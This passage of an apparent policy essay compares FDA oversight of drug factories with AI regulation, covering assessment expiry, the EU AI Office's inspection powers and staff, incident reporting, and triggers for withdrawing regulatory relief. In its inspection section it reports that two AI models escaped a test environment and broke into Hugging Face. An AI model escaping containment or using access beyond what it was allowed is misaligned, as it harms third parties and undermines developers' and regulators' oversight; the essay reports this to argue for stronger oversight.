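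Assessments of drug factories go out of date too, but an AI developer can change its policy, its training methods and its most capable model within the same few months. The first version of SB 813 would have partly addressed this by letting the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if new technology made the certifier's methods obsolete, but the designation would have lasted three years. An assessment that earns an AI developer relief should probably expire within a year, and sooner if the developer rewrites its safety framework.

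Limited evidence also makes it risky to copy FDA's rule that uncertainty about a factory should not by itself limit reporting relief. FDA usually has years of inspection records, while AI regulators have almost none.

### Inspection afterwards

The EU has the legal tools for inspection. According to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), the AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents, evaluate models and order a developer to fix problems. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

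It has few people to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That would be about seven for each of five frontier labs if the unit did nothing else, a far better ratio than FDA has for its thousands of drug sites. With so few companies, a regulator could examine each one every year, or keep staff there permanently, as proposed in the SAFE AI Act. FDA can justify lighter reporting partly because it has too many factories to watch closely. That argument is much weaker for AI, at least until there are more developers or the number of changes outgrows the staff.

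The EU lacks routine checking. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Developers that follow the code must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Those deadlines help only if the developer recognises the incident and reports it.

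A regulator can reasonably wait for a drug company to ask to sell a new tablet, because the tablet can't harm patients until somebody takes it. But as the incident shows, an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, so inspectors would need to see changes to models that the company uses only internally. A log of public releases would leave those changes out. An annual request for the full log, like the one FDA could make to drug factories, would be an easy first step.

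### A trigger for withdrawing relief

The Commission can act against a dangerous model. In September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Those powers apply to the product, whereas FDA's suspension of flexible reporting concerns how far the agency trusts the company to handle its *next* change. The EU has published no equivalent rule under which an event automatically ends the lighter scrutiny that developers earn by signing the code. A signatory that had a serious incident could still face more questions, and the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

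The first version of SB 813 would have let certifiers withdraw a certificate from a model that no longer met their requirements. A coalition of consumer and technology groups objected that the developer would still be protected while the certifier decided. FDA's trigger avoids that delay because it takes effect with an inspection verdict.

AI regulators have no inspection verdict to use, but a few events could serve instead. A serious incident or the discovery of an unreported change would be a good reason to return a developer to the ordinary rules until an inspector had investigated. A material change to the developer's safety framework should lead to a new assessment but not an automatic suspension, because developers also revise their frameworks to improve them. In California, SB 53 already requires large developers to publish such changes within 30 days and explain why they made them,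 so regulators would not have to search for them.
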